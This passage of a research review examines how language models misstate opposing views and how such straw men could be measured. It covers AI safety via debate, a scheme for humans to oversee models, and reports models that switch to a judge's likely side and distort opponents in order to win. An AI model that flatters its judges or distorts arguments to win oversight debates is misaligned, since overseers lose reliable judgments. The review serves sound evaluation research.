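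Some methods deserve to be disparaged, so four people used the definition above to judge which of 151 examples from published papers were straw men. They counted 42, 7, 40 and 12, and agreed on individual examples only slightly more often than chance. Labels from GPT-6 models matched the four people's labels no better than those labels matched each other.

The researchers deliberately included many uses that one annotator found annoying, so these numbers are not rates for the field. That annotator was annoyed by 11.5 per cent of the uses in 2026 papers. Weighting the sample to match that figure gives a very rough estimate that between 4 and 33 per cent of uses in 2026 papers reject a straw man, depending on the coder. People counting straw men in model-written essays will also disagree about what qualifies, even with a written definition.

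Zamaraeva and colleagues did not code the model-written papers for straw men, so a higher rate of "rather than" does not show that those papers contain more straw men. But on average, the three coders other than the annotator saw a straw man in 28 per cent of the annoying uses of the phrase, compared with 12 per cent of the acceptable ones.

A related habit, which the researchers call disavowal, became more common when models had to answer criticism. A disavowal qualifies a claim about the writer's own work, for example by calling it "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". None of the 90 uses the researchers checked from 2019 papers was a disavowal. In papers by two Claude models, the share of disavowals rose from 10.6 per cent in first drafts to 22.7 per cent in revisions responding to a critical review. In GPT-6-sol's papers, it rose from 6 to 26 per cent. However, a reviewer may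 have accused the paper of overclaiming, in which case the model did not invent the claim it rejected.

Training may encourage these contrasts. In three of four public collections of ranked answers, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that contained "rather than", with odds 9 to 37 per cent higher after adjusting for length. Four reward models also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with an ordinary clause of the same length. For three of them, the clause raised the score more if it had annoyed the annotator. The same annotator had seen a straw man in 29 of 41 annoying uses. This hints that reward models may favour straw men, but one person judged both which uses were annoying and which contained straw men. A test of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, at three stages of its training found no sign that learning from preferences had made the phrase more common.

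This evidence concerns scientific papers, where researchers argue for a method but don't usually set out to defeat anyone. It supports the idea that ordinary preferences can favor a sentence because it rejects a claim, whether or not anyone believes that claim.

### Conversations between models

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) looked for fallacies in conversations between simulated people. Each group had 140 members, all run by one of two small models, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The groups discussed whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In each exchange, one simulated person tried to persuade another, who accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and gave a reason.

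A separate program, trained to recognise 13 kinds of fallacy, labelled the texts. When opinions were evenly spread at the start, it found fallacies of relevance in almost half of the persuaders' statements. Fallacies of credibility, such as an appeal to authority, came next, and straw men were not among the frequent types.

The persuaders had little opportunity to use a straw man, because they gave their opinion before hearing any of the other side's reasons. The replies are more informative because they responded to an argument and could have distorted it. The program found the same two fallacies in the replies, along with some circular reasoning. But many of the replies accepted the argument, which left no reason to use a straw man against it.

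According to Cau and colleagues, an earlier study by Payandeh and colleagues found that straw men and false dilemmas were the most common fallacies in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This would be the most direct evidence that models use straw men in arguments, but the earlier study was mainly about how easily fallacies sway models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date.

The simulation also can't show that fallacies persuade. When opinions were evenly spread, Llama's simulated people changed their minds after about three-quarters of fallacious statements, but they accepted most opinions they heard, including ones they strongly disagreed with. Separating the effect of the fallacy from this general readiness to agree would require a comparison with sound arguments.

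### Replies to personal attacks

A debater can also avoid an argument by attacking the person who made it, which takes even less effort than a straw man. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, compared how politicians and models respond when somebody attacks their character. They took 97 such attacks from American presidential debates and gave them to five models, which replied either as a generic debater or as the candidate under attack. The researchers sorted the replies into three types:

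- **rebuttals**, which dispute the accusation, as when a candidate accused of lacking stamina describes a gruelling travel schedule;
- **undercutters**, which deny that the accusation supports the conclusion;
- **counterattacks**, which go after the accuser's character in return.

| Who replied | Rebuttals | Undercutters | Counterattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
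| Models as the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

On average, the models counterattacked about half as often as the politicians, so a setting that invites dirty tactics doesn't necessarily make models use them as much as people do. But the models differed widely. GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked in 2 to 3 per cent of its replies, and Gemini 3 Pro in about a quarter.

Gajewska and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to avoid abusive language. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same model with and without such training. Even if they are right, the explanation would not apply well to straw men, because a polite sentence can completely misstate an opponent's position, and training against abusive language would not discourage that.

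The researchers did not check whether the rebuttals answered what the attacker had meant, and in one of their examples the rebuttal apparently did not. In 1984 the 73-year-old Ronald Reagan joked that he would not exploit "my opponent's youth and inexperience". His opponent, Walter Mondale, was 56 and had been vice-president. Gemini 2.5, replying as a generic debater, defended youth as "fresh energy" and inexperience as freedom from past mistakes. It answered an accusation that Reagan had not seriously made, probably because it missed the joke. Anyone counting straw men in the rebuttals would have to decide whether to include a mistake like this.

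### Arguing for and against a preferred answer

AI safety researchers are particularly interested in models that argue to win. In a proposal called debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, which would let judges supervise models that know more than they do. Straw man arguments would undermine this if they helped the model defending the wrong answer win.

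Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models debate differently when they argue for the side they would have chosen. They put 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated these questions in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

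All four models won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, but the judge, Haiku, may already have shared the debaters' views. On a typical question, Haiku chose the same answer in about 85 per cent of its verdicts, whichever model was defending it. If most models share a view on a moral dilemma, the judge is likely to favour the debater who argues for it.

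GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's earlier answer and one against it, without being told which was which. It generally rated the arguments against the earlier answer as clearer and more relevant. It also rated them as more attacking, meaning that they focused more on the opponent's case and less on defending their own.

A model that has to defend an answer it would not have chosen seems to compensate by attacking the other side. This creates more chances to misstate the opponent's argument, but also more chances to quote it accurately, and nobody checked which the models did. Both arguments in each pair came from a model that was trying to win, so the comparison does not show how the model would have described the other side with nothing to gain.

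Trying to win did change which answer the models defended. In some of the debates, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with a model's earlier answer, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the judge's likely side, but rarely switched when given no information about the judge. Models that adapt their own position to an audience might also adapt their account of the opposing position. Voters who already think badly of the charge's supporters would then hear a version of the supporters' position that confirms their opinion.

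When they have no opponent, models may put less effort into addressing the other side. In the essays that Kim and colleagues collected, models followed a paragraph of rebuttal with another 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for people. Models moved straight to a proposal about twice as often as people did. A short rebuttal can be fair, but it leaves little room to describe the view it rejects.

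### When the opponent can answer

In a debate, people can object when a critic distorts their view, which makes the critic look careless or dishonest. Debate should therefore discourage straw men more than one-sided essays do, as long as the misrepresented side gets a turn to reply and the judge takes its correction seriously.

Debate rules can discourage straw men and weak men. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes judging rules that require debaters to quote every disagreement explicitly and address every major opposing argument, and that count unanswered arguments as conceded. The quotation rule makes straw men riskier because the judge can compare the quotation with the original. The requirement to address every major argument makes weak men riskier, since a critic who quoted the asthma claim word for word but ignored the points about buses and air quality would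 concede those points.

Speaking order also matters, because an opponent can't correct a straw man made in the final turn. In some of Carro and colleagues' debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before answering and had the last word. Haiku favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings by far more than chance would explain. The researchers didn't examine whether misstatements contributed to this, and an extra chance to respond would help an honest debater too.

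*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2026) found that models in informal debates could change the minds of both their human opponents and the audience. Yet the same models could not show that they understood deeper features of the debates, such as how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. A model that can't tell which premises an opponent's case depends on could easily attack one that doesn't matter. It would then be making a weak man argument by mistake, and might still win the debate. People who knew or suspected that they were dealing with an AI were more critical of its arguments, which may limit the harm.

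*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether straw men win debates. The researchers had models argue over who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. They then had a model rewrite one side's later turns to include either logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's thinking. Straw men were one of seven types of fallacy. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

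Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points (−3.9 to 18.0), so they may have had no effect. The experiment was too small to estimate the effect of straw men separately. The researchers kept only those rewritten debates that won over at least one of six judge models and put off none, so the average effect is probably larger than it would be for typical rewrites.

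More importantly, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so a debater whose argument had been distorted in the rewrite kept answering the original version and never objected to the distortion. Because debaters could not correct these distortions as they could in a live debate, the result could underestimate how well live debate protects against straw men.

Some judges noticed the trick without help. Of those who had seen a rewritten debate, 88 people, or about 30 per cent, correctly said which side showed bias. They had voted for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Being caught may therefore lose a debater votes, as assumed in the inequality. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had just voted against a debater may have been more willing to call that debater biased.

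The human judges also differed from Haiku in their response to speaking order. They identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. With judges like these, a speaker might gain more by misstating the other side's argument early than at the end, even though the opponent has more time to correct an early misstatement.

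## Measuring how faithfully a model states an opposing view

To count straw men in a model's essays or debates, a researcher needs a standard version of the opposing view to compare with the model's restatement. If the view is support for a driving charge, the standard could be what most supporters say, what their best speakers say, or the strongest case anyone could build. An essay can match one of these but not the others, so researchers who use different standards may disagree about whether it contains a straw man.

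### Typical, best and strongest versions

The typical version contains the reasons given by most people who hold the view. A resident who wants to know why her neighbours support the charge needs this version, and a researcher can identify it with a survey. But people often can't say much in defence of a view they hold. If most supporters said only that there are too many cars, a critic could refute them without addressing the campaign's case.

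A critic who wants to reject the charge altogether should answer the best advocates' version. Scoring against this version also catches a weak man, which might pass if compared with the typical version. However, advocates' reasons can differ from those of the people they speak for. A transport economist, for example, may back the charge for reasons that few other supporters have heard.

Steelmanning aims for the strongest version of an opposing view that anyone could build. If the question is whether the city should charge drivers, it doesn't matter who thought of an argument. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger's essay, defends steelmanning on these grounds. Its author usually wants to understand the world more than other people's beliefs about it, and compares steelmanning to improving a colleague's suggested change to a computer program.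 A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bensinger's essay gives the example of a philosophy paper that attacks another paper's argument, where readers need to know if that argument fails but a similar one works.

Bensinger objects in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* that steelmanning distracts from the factual question of what a person believes. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". This can happen when critics repair an argument with their own assumptions. For example, an economist who turns the case for the charge into a calculation about delays might leave out the extra buses, which are the supporters' answer to the objection about low-paid workers.

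*in favor of steelmanning* suggests openly treating a steelman as fan fiction about someone's idea. This label prevents the false attribution that makes an iron man misleading. It does not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because a labelled steelman can still be worse than the original argument. *On the Contrary* accepts that some people make arguments worse while believing they are improving them. It recommends the Ideological Turing Test as a remedy, but regards needing the test as a sign that a discussion has gone wrong. One commenter there proposes applying steelmanning to positions and the Ideological Turing Test to people.

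That division works well for testing models. A model asked for the best case for the charge should give the strongest version, while one asked what supporters think should give the version they hold. A test for straw men has to use the version supporters hold, because that is what a straw man misstates. The strongest version would also be a poor standard because nobody knows exactly what it is, and a model could lose points for leaving out an argument that no supporter has ever made.

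### When holders disagree

Supporters of the charge may disagree with one another. Bus passengers want punctual buses, parents on the main roads want cleaner air, and a few people want no cars in the centre at all. A summary that attributes all these reasons to "supporters" might not match the view of any one of them. A safer summary attributes to supporters in general only what a large share of them say, and names the group that holds each of the other reasons.

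Researchers who choose the best version of the opposing view themselves can easily choose one that suits their hypothesis. They could instead collect several statements from supporters and have a separate sample of supporters vote on which one puts their case best, before anyone has seen the model's text. If different groups of supporters, such as passengers and parents, choose different statements, the researchers can keep both and score the model against each.

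Some researchers rely on experts to judge the answers. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested seven models on the philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick's theories of justice. They described a world of thinking geometric shapes in which shapes with fewer angles get into the ruling council more easily, and asked what each philosopher would do to make it just. They graded the answers like student essays, using their own understanding of the two theories as the standard.

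Measuring how faithfully a model states a view is practical when the view has an author who wrote it down. Even then, readers can disagree about what the author meant. Asghari and Biały note that some readers see Rawls as a defender of the American welfare state, while others see him as an ally of trickle-down economics. A grader therefore has to choose an interpretation. Supporters of a charge for driving have no founding text, and an expert on their views may never have held those views.

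### The Ideological Turing Test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test on the website Econlib (2011) to check a claim by another economist, Paul Krugman. Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but not vice versa. Under Caplan's proposal, he would join five liberal social scientists with doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win. Voters who guessed at random would identify the impostor one time in six.

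Caplan wanted the test to compare similar people, rather than an academic on one side with an entertainer on the other. His readers raised other problems. One thought that people can repeat an argument without understanding why anyone accepts its premises. Another expected impostors to sound unconvinced, however much they knew. A third, who is Jewish, was sure of passing as a Christian more easily than Christian friends could pass as Jews, because members of a minority learn the majority's views by living among the majority.

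*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, describes a later experiment without questioning. Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols asked 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans. Half had to write as a member of the other party. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real. Writers could earn a bonus for being believed, and readers could earn one for guessing correctly.

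The readers did no better than chance at telling real statements from fakes, even with statements presented as coming from their own party. They tended to believe what they read, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A statistical model got about 70 per cent right, so the fakes differed from the real statements in some way that people missed. GPT-4 judged 48 of the statements in 2024 and classified even more of the fakes as real than people did.

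These results may show that partisans understand each other, or that the test was too easy. Most people in the United States know roughly what each party stands for, and a writer with only 100 words to fill can keep to well-known positions. A commenter pointed out that nobody could tell whether "I am a Republican" was written by a Republican, and that a paragraph may not be much easier to judge. Asking the writers questions would make the test harder, because someone pretending to support the driving charge might write a convincing paragraph about clean air but be unable to say who is exempt.

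Mike Yeomans got a less encouraging result in *The straw man effect* (2022). He asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health reform, to give the most common arguments on both sides. They were not very good at imitating their opponents or at telling imitations from genuine arguments. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not the other side. The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, so a poor restatement can also be too mild.

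An interactive version of the test is feasible. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people defend their own side or the opposite one, either in a debate or in writing. They designed the exercise as a game to reduce hostility between opponents, but it could also test how well a model defends an opposing view under questioning.

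When a model imitates a view's supporters, a judge may catch it because its prose is too tidy, or believe it because it includes a spelling mistake and an everyday anecdote. These features have little to do with whether the model understands the view. Bensinger cares only about the substance of someone's beliefs and reasoning, not their jargon or way of speaking. Researchers could get closer to judging substance alone by having an editor put the genuine and imitated statements into the same plain style, although the editor might introduce distortions.

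### Endorsement by holders

People who hold a view can also say directly whether they agree with a restatement of it. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* recounts a 1972 experiment in which Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other hawks then rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and other doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

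Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a more detailed version of the test in Britain. They recruited 600 people from both sides of three disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

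An imitation passed the absolute test when someone who held the imitated view rated it 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree"). It passed the relative test when that person's rating was at least as high as the average rating, rounded to a whole number, for that side's own reasons.

| View being imitated | Average rating of holders' own reasons | Average rating of imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
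|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Non-vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| For vaccination | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccination | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |

The second row shows why a test needs a baseline. Non-vegans rated vegans' imitations of their reasons for eating meat almost exactly as highly as their own side's reasons, but they were lukewarm about both. The absolute test therefore makes vegans look very bad at imitating non-vegans, and even a model that restated the non-vegan case perfectly would have failed it most of the time.

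The relative test also has a flaw. The non-vegan average of 4.49 rounds down to 4, which stands for "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation passed whenever a non-vegan did not disagree with it. A slightly higher average would have rounded up to 5 and made the test much harder. Comparing the average ratings avoids this problem, and the imitations averaged lower than the genuine reasons for every view, most clearly on vaccines.

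Brand and colleagues also made the imitations look fairer than they were by editing them. They put all the reasons into the first person and removed insults, because many people had been sarcastic about their opponents. This was sensible for studying what people know about the other side's reasons, but researchers studying straw men should also score the original text, because the insults are part of what they are measuring.

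People who passed were somewhat less likely to consider their opponents ignorant or immoral. But those who said they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents were no better at imitating them. This suggests that training a model on more text about a dispute might not improve its imitations much.

Agreement is a limited measure of faithfulness. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons that opponents would give, not their best reasons, so the safest strategy is to offer something common and agreeable. Supporters of the charge would endorse "I like clean air", for example. People who hold a view may also approve of an argument they never had in mind, as the councillor who hates traffic might, and Stevens argues that they can even accept a distorted account of their own reasons. It would be useful to also ask them, "Does this leave out anything important?"

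### Reasons included and reasons invented

Coverage deals with omissions by comparing a restatement with a list of the holders' reasons. If H is the set of reasons that holders give and V is the set that the restatement attributes to them, then

coverage = (number of reasons in both H and V) / (number of reasons in H)

A second score, precision, is the share of attributed reasons that holders do give:

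precision = (number of reasons in both H and V) / (number of reasons in V)

A weak man has low coverage but can have perfect precision, while a hollow man has low precision. To calculate coverage and precision, researchers ask a sample of people who hold the view to explain why in their own words, and group the answers that give the same reason. They then list the reasons in the model's text and match them to the reasons people gave.

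The scores depend on how reasons are grouped. If "my bus takes forty minutes to cover two miles" and "congestion makes public transport less reliable" count as the same reason, a vague summary gets a perfect score. The list of holders' reasons is also never complete. A small sample will miss uncommon reasons, which raises coverage and lowers precision, so scores are only comparable between samples of the same size, as with the unique rate. Kim and colleagues' samples were also too small to show which of the models' arguments were invented.

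The plain version of coverage counts every reason equally. Suppose half of the supporters give punctual buses as their main reason, 30 per cent give the extra buses that the charge would pay for, and 20 per cent give cleaner air. A restatement that mentions only cleaner air covers one reason in three, but the main reason of only one supporter in five. Weighting each reason by the share of supporters who put it first gives the restatement a lower score for leaving out the two more common reasons.

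Neither score would reflect the missing exemption in the hospital cleaner story, because an exemption is a term of the proposal, not a reason for it. The list should therefore also include the conditions supporters attach to the charge and the drawbacks they admit. Researchers should limit the length of the restatement too, since a model could otherwise get high coverage by listing as many reasons as possible.

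### Reconstructing an argument

A list of reasons doesn't show how they fit together. Argument reconstruction does, by writing an argument out as premises and a conclusion, including premises that the speaker left unstated. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, automated this and call a reconstruction faithful if it preserves the argument's intent without adding or distorting information. Their system works in a loop:

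1. A language model looks for fallacies, so that the reconstruction can keep the argument's faults instead of repairing them.
2. The model writes out the premises and the conclusion.
3. It translates them into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the premises imply the conclusion and removes any that no proof needs.
4. The model translates the result back into English, and a judge model compares it with the original.
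5. If the reconstruction fails a check, the model gets feedback and tries again.

Arguments whose logical form is faulty skip the logic check, because a faithful reconstruction of them ought to fail it.

In the fourth step, the judge model separately scores accuracy (no premise is misinterpreted), completeness (no necessary premise is missing) and parsimony (no premise is unnecessary). Ryu and colleagues split faithfulness into these three criteria because an earlier system with a single criterion missed many errors. GPT-5.2 found misrepresented premises in 44.2 per cent of that system's reconstructions, missing premises in 20.0 per cent and unnecessary ones in 48.3 per cent. An example of a misrepresented premise is changing "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" to "All medicines reduce cold symptoms". The second claim is obviously false, and refuting it would be attacking a straw man.

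A human expert checked 120 of the judge model's decisions about which of two reconstructions was more faithful and accepted 89.2 per cent of them. This is encouraging, but people tend to agree more with a judge when they review its decisions than when they decide independently. The loop itself did little to improve faithfulness. When GPT-5.2 simply followed a prompt and reasoned at length, the judge preferred its reconstruction to the system's in 48.8 per cent of comparisons that did not end in a tie. The system had a clear advantage in logical validity, since all of its reconstructions were valid, compared with 80.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's.

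Making an argument valid can make it less faithful to the original. To make a merely probable argument valid, Ryu and colleagues add a premise saying that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. Suppose a supporter says that similar charges reduced traffic in other cities, so this one probably will too. The reconstruction could include the premise "If charges reduced traffic in other cities, this one will reduce traffic here", which a critic can attack much more easily than the cautious original. About 41 per cent of the premises in the researchers' collection of 3,175 arguments were implicit, so there are many opportunities for such changes.

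Ryu and colleagues did not test how models reconstruct views they are arguing against. A researcher could test this by reconstructing the supporters' statement and the model's restatement separately, then comparing them premise by premise. This would show whether the model had made a premise more general or separated a reason from its conclusion.

### Detecting straw men directly

The most direct method is to ask people or a judge model whether a text contains a straw man. The judges need to see the original view, or at least a good account of it. Readers in Younis's pre-test, who saw the original, could tell distorted restatements from faithful ones, but the people who coded "rather than" sentences for straw men agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

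Researchers would probably do better to ask narrower questions than whether something is a straw man, such as whether the restatement adds a claim, whether it leaves out a condition, and whether the refutation would still work against the original. Coders should also see a similar mix of faithful and distorted texts from each model because, as Zamaraeva and colleagues note, people apply a label more or less readily depending on how common it is in their sample. Tone can also interfere. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that emotional framing by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies.

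No study appears to report how accurately current models detect straw men when they can compare a restatement with what the people who hold the view actually said. The closest results are for related tasks. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) measured how well models resist being misled by ten kinds of fallacy, and straw men were one of the two most effective kinds. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored only 57.0 per cent for resisting them. But a model can recognise a straw man and still be misled by it, and the models tested are old.

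*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) provides indirect evidence on newer models, which were given falsified definitions of technical terms. Most of the models rejected between 89.6 and 96.2 per cent of the definitions, but Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on rejected only 63.0 per cent, and often described the mistake correctly but accepted the definition anyway. All the models were better at detecting a changed meaning than a crucial omission. If the same holds for political views, a judge model will detect "every resident must pay" more often than a missing exemption, and researchers should read its reasons as well as its verdicts.

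A detector with 90 per cent accuracy can greatly overstate the number of straw men when they are rare. If 100 of 1,000 restatements are straw men, the detector finds 90 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 faithful restatements. Half of its flags are therefore wrong, and the measured rate is 18 per cent instead of 10.

### The rebuttal gap

A straw man is useful to a critic because it is easier to refute than the real view, and none of these methods measures that. A new measure, the rebuttal gap, would do so. It is only a proposal so far. For a model's version of a view,

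G = R(model's version) − R(holders' best version)

where R is the share of judges who find that the best available rebuttal of a version succeeds. If G is above zero, the model has made the view easier to rebut. If G is below zero, it has made the view harder to rebut and may have built an iron man.

A researcher could measure the gap in four steps:

1. Holders write statements of their case at a fixed length, and other holders choose the best one.
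2. The model states the view at the same length.
3. Skilled opponents write the same number of rebuttals to each version, and a first group of judges picks the most effective one for each.
4. A second group of judges decides whether these rebuttals succeed. Each judge sees one version and its rebuttal, and nothing else.

The second group is necessary because the rebuttal that wins in the first group probably wins partly by luck. The opponents must put equal effort into every version, or G will partly measure how hard they tried.

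Researchers should report coverage and precision along with G, because G alone does not show whether a restatement is faithful. If a model replaced the supporters' best argument with an equally good one that none of them accepts, G would be zero, but coverage and precision would reveal the swap.

A positive gap can also come from ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the supporters' reasons will state them badly whatever its task. To separate ignorance from the effect of wanting to win, the researcher asks the same model for a neutral summary and for a text that argues against the view, and subtracts one gap from the other:

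G(arguing) − G(neutral) = R(arguing version) − R(neutral version)

The supporters' best statement of their view cancels out of the estimate of the effect of arguing. Researchers who disagree about which statement is best will therefore get different values of G but the same estimate.

The two prompts have to produce comparable texts. An essay against the charge may describe the supporters' case in a single sentence, which would be easier to attack than a full summary because it is short. The researcher can ask for a 100-word paragraph on the supporters' case in both tasks, although that request might make the essay fairer than usual. The researcher can also include the supporters' own statement in both prompts. If the essay's version is still much easier to rebut than the summary, a lack of information about their case is unlikely to be the reason.

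### The driving charge as an example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose supporters choose this as their best version: "Drivers would pay to enter the centre at peak hours, with residents on low incomes exempt. Buses would no longer stand in queues of cars, and the air along the main roads would be cleaner. The money would pay for more buses, so workers who earn slightly too much to be exempt would have a cheaper way to get to work." The best rebuttal is that the charge would start before the new buses arrived, and 30 per cent of the judges think this rebuttal succeeds.

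The model's neutral summary is accurate but bland: "Supporters expect less congestion, cleaner air and more money for buses, with an exemption for residents on low incomes." It leaves out how the buses would help workers just above the income threshold, so 40 per cent of judges accept the best rebuttal.

The model then writes two essays against the charge. The first says that supporters want every resident to pay, whatever they earn, to make the air cleaner. The second says that supporters want drivers to pay at peak hours, with low-income residents exempt, to make the air along the main roads cleaner. The best rebuttal to the second version is that electric cars will clean up the air anyway.

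| Version | Supporters who endorse it | Reasons covered | Judges who accept the best rebuttal (R) | Rebuttal gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' best version | 92% | 3 of 3 | 30% | 0 |
| Model's neutral summary | 88% | 3 of 3 | 40% | 10 points |
| First essay | 12% | 1 of 3 | 75% | 45 points |
| Second essay | 86% | 1 of 3 | 60% | 30 points |

Arguing accounts for 35 points of the first essay's gap (75 − 40) and 20 points of the second's (60 − 40). The remaining 10 points in each gap also appear in the neutral summary, so they probably reflect information the model lacks or omits even when it isn't asked to argue a side.

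The first essay is an ordinary straw man, and supporters reject it. The second is harder to catch. Supporters endorse it because they do want cleaner air and support the exemption, and its precision is perfect because the one reason it gives is genuine. But it omits their best reason, the extra buses, so the critic can rebut it much more easily. The essay would pass a fact-check or an endorsement rating, but coverage and the rebuttal gap would both reveal a problem.

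### Biased judges and unequal lengths

People judge rebuttals partly by whether they like the conclusion. An opponent of the charge may accept any rebuttal of it, and a supporter may accept none. Assigning judges to versions at random keeps this bias from favouring one version, but the bias can still shrink the measured gap between versions. If half the judges accept every rebuttal, the gap will be half as large as it would be with attentive judges. Researchers should therefore recruit supporters, opponents and undecided people, and report each group's answers separately.

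Judge models are sensitive to wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political questions worded to favour one side or the other. Switching between the two sides' preferred terms moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and switching the premises built into the question moved it by 1.14. Changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed models. A judge model might therefore accept a rebuttal when a policy is called "the tax on drivers" but reject it when the same policy is called "the clean air charge". Using one neutral name in every version would prevent this, but if the model being tested chose a loaded name itself, the researcher should also score the original text.

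Using several models as judges is better than using one because it reduces the influence of any single model's quirks. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classified political answers by a majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral. Ryu and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge its own reconstructions, then repeated the comparison with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that their system still did better. A majority vote can't correct a bias that all the judges share, so people still need to check a sample of the verdicts.

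Reply length can distort almost any of these scores. In *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of how often models produce fallacies, the average reply ranged from 65 tokens (short pieces of text) for Grok 4.3 to 493 for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers counted how many of three types of fallacy were present and divided by length. Dividing by length stops longer replies from scoring worse just because they have more room for fallacies, but it can penalise short ones. A 65-token reply with one type of fallacy scores 1.5 per 100 tokens, while a 493-token reply with all three types scores only 0.6. Setting the same length for every model in advance is better than correcting for length afterwards.

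Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research showing that raters and reward models favour longer answers, lists and bold text, any of which could make a rebuttal seem stronger than its argument is. An editor can remove the formatting before the judges see the rebuttal.

### How many judges and how many issues

In the invented example, the effect of arguing in the second essay would be 20 points. With 200 judges for each version, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. With 50 judges for each, it would be about 19 points, nearly as large as the effect. A researcher would need about 385 judges per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, such as 40 per cent against 50.

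Adding judges cannot make up for too few issues, because a model might caricature supporters of a driving charge but describe both sides of a school uniform dispute well. If the true effect of arguing varies between issues with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study of four issues would have a standard error of at least 10 points, however many judges it used. A study of 100 issues could reduce this to about 2 points.

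Repeating the same prompt adds little information, so the analysis should treat the replies as a group. *DeflectBench* collected five replies to every combination of claim and prompt, and in about 92 per cent of combinations, GPT-5.5 either refused all five times or never refused. The analysis should also count refusals separately. If a model declines to argue about the most heated issues, its average gap will cover only the issues it wrote about, where it may be least likely to misstate the other side.

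## What tests of political even-handedness detect

Nobody has yet measured the rebuttal gap, but AI developers test their models for political bias, and some publish the scores. These tests mostly measure even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats both sides of a dispute equally well. A model can be even-handed and still misrepresent both sides, if it misrepresents them equally.

The scores matter commercially in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that an executive order requires companies doing business with the government to keep their chatbots free of political bias, although there is no consensus on what counts as bias.

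### How the Paired Prompts test works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an automated version of its Paired Prompts test in November 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in American politics. The two requests in a pair concern the same topic but come from opposite political positions. The pairs cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence.

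Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives the grading rules:

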